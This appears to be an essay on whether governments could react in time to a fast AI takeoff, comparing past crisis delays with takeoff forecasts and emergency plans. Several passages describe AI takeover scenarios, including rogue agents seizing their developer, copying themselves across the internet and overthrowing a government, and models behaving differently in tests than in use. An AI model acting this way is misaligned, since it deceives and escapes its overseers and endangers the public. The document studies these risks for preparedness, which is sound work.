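Suppose a warning arrives 200 days before a one-year takeoff begins, the point of no return comes halfway through the takeoff, and shutting down the dangerous projects takes 30 days. The government then has 200 + 183 − 30 = 353 days to give the order. If the warning arrives on the first day of the takeoff instead, the government has 153 days.

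### Past delays and three takeoffs

The table below uses a simpler case in which the warning arrives on the day the takeoff begins, the government can act until the last day, and its order takes effect at once. The first assumption gives governments less time than they could have if the warning came earlier, while the other two give them more time than they are likely to have.

| Central warning-to-action time | Six-week takeoff (42 days) | One-year takeoff (365 days) | Three-year takeoff (1,095 days) |
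| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 in Britain, 53 days | 11 days late | 312 days to spare | 1,042 days to spare |
| September 11, 235 days | 193 days late | 130 days to spare | 860 days to spare |
| Financial crisis, 1,144 days | 1,102 days late | 779 days late | 49 days late |
| AI in the US and Britain, 675 days so far | At least 633 days late | At least 310 days late | At most 420 days to spare |

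All of these governments would be too slow for a six-week takeoff. In a one-year takeoff, whether a government acted in time would depend on which crisis AI resembles. A government that moved as fast as the United States did in 2001 would have about four months to spare, while one that moved as slowly as it did before 2008 would be two years late.

Counting from other defensible dates gives delays of 42 to 1,192 days for September 11 and 214 to 3,065 days for the financial crisis, so either response could have taken less or more than a year. Only the British delay, at 46 to 83 days, is longer than six weeks and shorter than a year whichever date is used. All three crises are also famous because warnings failed. By contrast, Kennedy announced the blockade eight days after the photographs of Soviet missiles, which is within even a six-week limit.

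### How long a takeoff might last

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by a small forecasting group, produced takeoffs ranging from ones that took a few months to ones that fizzled out until computing power grew. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the results for what the model leaves out. Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from doing all of a leading company's coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three years. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best people at nearly every mental task. Under these estimates and the table's assumptions, a government that took 235 days to act would be in time in at least 70% of takeoffs, and one that took 1,144 days would be in time in at most 40%.

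The range is wide partly because AI that does AI research can speed up its own improvement, and nobody knows by how much. The forecasters measure progress by how many times faster AI makes that research. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published a scenario whose underlying model had each doubling of this speed-up take about 70% as long as the one before. In the median case of the newer model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only the AI's judgement about research improves. If the first doubling takes three months (an invented figure), ten doublings take:

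3 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹) ≈ 10 months

3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2⁹) ≈ 78 months

A modest disagreement about one number can change the estimated length of a takeoff from ten months to six and a half years. The real gap would be smaller, because the longer estimate ignores growth in computing power. The AI Futures Project found that doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations, and were at least as fast as in *AI 2027* in 17%. The second share rose to 35% among simulations in which superhuman coding arrived in 2027, so an early takeoff may also be a fast one. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, was not sure that this link is real.

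Forecasts of when a takeoff will begin changed sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 16 August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. The evaluation group METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. On 10 November, every forecaster in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that such AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

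Others disagree less than one might expect. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Paul Christiano, whose economic test of takeoff speed dates from a calmer period, now sits on OpenAI's board. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is a one in three chance that AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows progress (interview summarised in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano puts the risk that AI actually takes over in the next year at about 10%.

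In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that the world needs a serious plan at either probability.

A government that waits for forecasters to agree may still be waiting when the takeoff starts. Ordinary delays can also leave it behind. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their expected date about a year earlier in the 86 days between August and November. In 2001, the American cabinet committee on national security took more than twice that long to hold one meeting on al Qaeda.

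### When the shorter clock is the right one

The delays are much shorter when counted from the trigger event. Governments took decisive action after 6 days in 2001, 10 days in Britain in 2020 and 29 days in 2008, all of which would fit into a six-week takeoff.

These figures apply only if the takeoff causes a visible, survivable harm early enough for a government to prevent the rest. Suppose that harm comes halfway through the takeoff and the point of no return comes three-quarters of the way through. In a one-year takeoff, the government has 91 days between the harm and that point, which is enough for all three responses even if carrying out the order takes 30 days. In a six-week takeoff, it has ten and a half days. The government of 2008 would be too late, and the other two would be in time only if they carried out their orders in less than five days.

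A harm that triggers fast government action may not come halfway through an AI takeoff, or at all. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was alarming but has not triggered such action so far.

A fast response after the harm can still help, but only while people can regain control of the AI, which depends on the AI's abilities at that point. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. A lockdown in late March 2020 came too late for thousands of people but still saved others. Late action may not help at all once an AI controls the systems that people would use to stop it.

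### Whether the pandemic is a fair comparison

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Victoria Krakovna uses particular failures in the pandemic to argue that institutions would waste a slow takeoff. Krakovna notes that the world had some experience from SARS, but the new virus could spread from people without symptoms, so the old lessons did not fully apply. General AI might differ from earlier AI in a similar way. Agreement on the danger also came late. Well into March 2020, people who dismissed the virus looked prudent, while those who wanted to act early seemed to be panicking.

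In a later comment, Krakovna was slightly more hopeful. Governments generally acted faster against the Omicron variant than against the original virus, although Britain and Canada banned travel after Omicron was already spreading at home. This suggested that institutions improve with practice, at least on warnings like ones they have seen before. Taiwan after SARS and Valencia after its flood support that view. Practice on weaker AI might also help if the dangers stay similar as AI improves.

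The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied to Krakovna that powerful AI would have new effects, but that the reasons why AI pursues goals its developers did not intend would change much less. People could therefore study those reasons in weaker systems and prevent the failure instead of racing to contain it. Shah also noted that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was probably too slow for the virus, but it would be easily fast enough for a takeoff that lasts years.

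Shah's estimate is close to the 53 days measured for Britain. But Shah also acknowledged that AI might never produce the sense of crisis that made governments hurry in 2020, which could undermine most of the argument. Without a crisis, the better comparison is American mortgage lending, where a danger grew for years and strict rules came after the bad loans had been made. A delay that long would last through an entire three-year takeoff. Shah also accepted that governments failed at familiar problems during the pandemic, so the novelty of the virus does not excuse those failures.

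*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, an essay that considers the whole pandemic, not just its first months, predicts that governments would muddle through. They would neither ban advanced AI nor fail completely, and partial solutions would have to suffice. The essay sets aside takeoffs that last hours, days or weeks. A reader replied that muddling through is reassuring only if humanity survives the typical outcome, which is the point in dispute.

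### Whether a warning shot would help

In 2021 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, advised people worried about AI to treat the pandemic as a practice run and work on biological risks first. Soares argued that if governments learned from any disaster, they should now ban the riskiest gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Stopping this research should be far easier than stopping AI, because few scientists do it and public money often funds it, while AI has enormous commercial interests behind it. Yet campaigners achieved almost nothing, and Soares concluded that a warning shot about AI would probably change little.

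That is only one test, and an imperfect one, because nobody has established that research caused the pandemic. Critics of Soares pointed to cases where governments did act strongly, such as the year-2000 repairs and asteroid tracking. Another reply was that campaigners for ordinary reforms expect to need six to ten years and to fail several times first. This is a fair defence of governments in general, but six to ten years is too slow for a takeoff that lasts one year.

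Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave further reasons for doubt in *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 supplement to their book on superintelligence. They argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy first attempt, so a warning shot would come from a weaker system and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend itself. They add that the danger need not grow in proportion to ability, and that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

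They also doubt that developers could learn enough from a near miss. When fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA's engineers understood every component and could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. AI companies cannot trace a model's misbehaviour this way, so they retrain the model until the misbehaviour becomes rare.

The paper's two recent examples are less one-sided than they first appear. It says that COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on dangerous virus research, but a note acknowledges that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for it, which is a partial response that took five years. The paper also observes that after September 11 the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. It concludes that a shock helps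 whoever has prepared for it, so people who want to halt AI development should prepare now. The bank rescue and the Afghan war plan fit this conclusion, since both drew on earlier work. The argument is more against waiting for a warning shot than against the usefulness of one.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, worried that a warning might come six weeks before the disaster rather than six years. He also worried that fear alone would not give officials an accurate understanding of the problem, and that hasty rules might mostly slow the most careful developers.

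On the central estimates, all three past governments would have had enough time to act in six years. Six weeks would be enough only if governments treated the warning as a trigger event. If they then moved as fast as governments did in 2001, 2020 and 2008, they would have between 13 and 36 days left to carry out the order.

The Cuban missile crisis partly supports the argument that leaders will act early on AI because it threatens their own lives. Kennedy acted before the missiles had harmed anyone, but only after a photograph had confirmed his CIA director's warning. Personal danger seems to make leaders act faster once they believe a warning, but it's much less clear that it makes them believe one. There may be no evidence of danger from AI as convincing as an aerial photograph.

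### Where AI differs from past dangers

Hospital doctors, who had no reason to keep it quiet, were the first to notice COVID-19, in December 2019. The first signs of a dangerous AI will probably appear inside a company instead. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks. In Christiano's scenario, as Häggström summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), a group of rogue AI agents first takes control of the company that made them. The agents then copy themselves elsewhere and spread through the internet before they overthrow the government. Officials could miss the takeover of the company entirely. However, a company that notices the danger can stop its own model without persuading anyone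 else, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did within days in 2026.

An AI may also hide signs of danger. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. A virus can spread unnoticed, but it doesn't change how it behaves when a laboratory examines it. Al Qaeda is a closer comparison in this respect, because its members deliberately concealed their plot, and no American agency learned the place, method and date before the attack.

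Both of these differences make the delay for AI longer than the historical figures suggest, but the long run of warnings since 2023 gave governments a head start that the table of takeoffs leaves out. If the point of no return comes at the end of 2027, which Mowshowitz calls a realistic but unlikely possibility, governments had 1,066 days from the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. By 5 December 2026, 675 of those days had passed and 391 were left.

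At the pace of the bank rescue, decisive action would come in March 2028, 78 days too late. At the pace of 2001, it would have come in September 2025. If the takeoff comes closer to Erdil's 2040, even the slowest of these governments would act years before it. The head start is therefore useful mainly if the takeoff comes late, because most of it has already passed if the takeoff comes soon.

AI could also speed up governments by searching for early signs of trouble, checking evidence and drafting orders or laws. But those tasks rarely caused the longest delays in past crises. The bank rescue plan and Clarke's proposals on al Qaeda were both largely ready months before the government adopted them. AI advisers would save the most time if leaders trusted them, which may be hard in a crisis about whether AI can be trusted.

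The most hopeful difference is that people control the speed of AI development. Companies decide each month how fast to push AI forward, whereas the new virus spread at its own pace until governments stopped it. Patel reports that Christiano thinks the companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. Otherwise another country could steal a dangerous system, and the company that built it could no longer slow development. Christiano sees a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

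A pause would help even if governments acted no faster than they have in the past. After a delay of 675 days, government action would come too late in a one-year takeoff, but it would come in time if a pause stretched the takeoff to three years and the delay ended before the takeoff did. But if companies won't pause voluntarily, governments would have to order them to, and that order would be subject to the same delay.

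### Why the failures tend to come together

In a fast AI takeoff, whether a warning comes late and whether the government reacts too slowly are probably not independent, so the overall risk can't be estimated by multiplying their probabilities.

A reaction that would have been fast enough after an early warning can be too slow after a late one. Somani and colleagues note that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. A fast takeoff causes both a late warning and a reaction that is too slow. Gruetzemacher expects that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions and be very hard to detect in time. A government that has no right to inspect companies' models is likely to hear of trouble late and to lack the power to stop it.

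The table shows 100 invented takeoffs. The warning comes late in 30 of them and the government reacts too slowly in 40.

| | Government reacts in time | Government reacts too slowly | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning comes early | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Warning comes late | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Multiplying 30% by 40% gives 12 takeoffs out of 100 in which both things go wrong, but here both go wrong in 24. Both go right in 54, where multiplication gives 42. Multiplication therefore understates the risk if a disaster requires both failures, and overstates it if either failure alone is enough.

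A takeoff has a single deadline, so time lost at one stage leaves less for the next. In the Thai outbreak records, the three steps seem to have been independent of one another, since multiplying their success rates gave almost exactly the share of outbreaks that met all three targets. But the 7-1-7 target gives officials a fresh seven days for the response however late they detected the outbreak.

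However, a late warning is more likely to come with visible harm, which makes officials act faster. Nobody has the data to estimate how strong this effect would be for AI, and it would help only if enough time remained.

### What emergency plans could shorten

Several groups have proposed plans for responding to a loss of control over AI. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) recommends that the US government borrow methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take or when they will come. Such plans could shorten some stages of the delay much more than others.

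For detection and transmission, Somani and colleagues recommend shared criteria for recognising a loss of control, standard tests, tracking of large computing resources, mandatory reporting and protection for employees who speak out. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers test their models for dangerous abilities at set intervals and commit in advance to particular safeguards at each level of ability. Regular tests could reveal a danger before any harm occurs, but they depend on the AI not hiding what it can do. Reporting rules help only after somebody has noticed a problem.

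Planning is less able to make leaders believe a warning sooner. Thresholds agreed in advance leave less to persuade them of, because the argument about what a test result means has already taken place. Exercises may also make an unfamiliar danger seem more real. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players formed a mock Principals Committee and had to advise on an American response to an AI crisis. Such exercises are cheap, but the players know that a crisis is coming, which real officials took longest to accept.

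Planning could probably save the most time on authorisation. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* also raises the problem of who decides that an incident has become an international emergency. In Valencia, officials spent the last hours before the phone alert on similar questions.

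China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and its emergency law sets out four phases, from prevention to reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues propose adding thresholds for dangerous AI abilities to the first two phases, because China's existing AI rules mostly concern content and ordinary security.

A superintelligence strategy from RAND, an American think tank, also includes "break-glass plans" for crises, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. Such plans are of limited use without legal authority. The Treasury had a bank rescue memo with almost the same name by April 2008, but officials had no power to carry it out until October.

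For execution, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Both work at MIRI and expect that a halt will be necessary, but they argue that even people who doubt this should want the ability to stop. Gruetzemacher proposes different measures depending on the cause. If many AI systems get out of hand by accident, automatic circuit-breakers could interrupt them, much as stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too fast. If an AI is working against people, officials would need to escalate step by step, in the extreme case by cutting off electricity over large areas.

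The cost-loss rule supports treating these measures differently. An automatic pause that people can reverse in minutes does little harm, so it makes sense even if most of the alarms that trigger it are false, as with Japan's earthquake warnings. Cutting off electricity could kill many people, so leaders would demand much stronger evidence and would probably hesitate. Gruetzemacher suggests reducing that hesitation by protecting food, medicine and power supplies in advance, since leaders who expect a shutdown to do less harm will order it sooner.

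Governments would have to complete nearly all of this work before the emergency, and that also takes time. The European Union's duties for developers took effect 795 days after the statement on extinction. If an international off switch took equally long, counting from December 2026, it would be ready in February 2029. That might be early enough on Erdil's forecast, but on Lifland and colleagues' forecast the switch would come more than a year after AI had probably replaced AI researchers.
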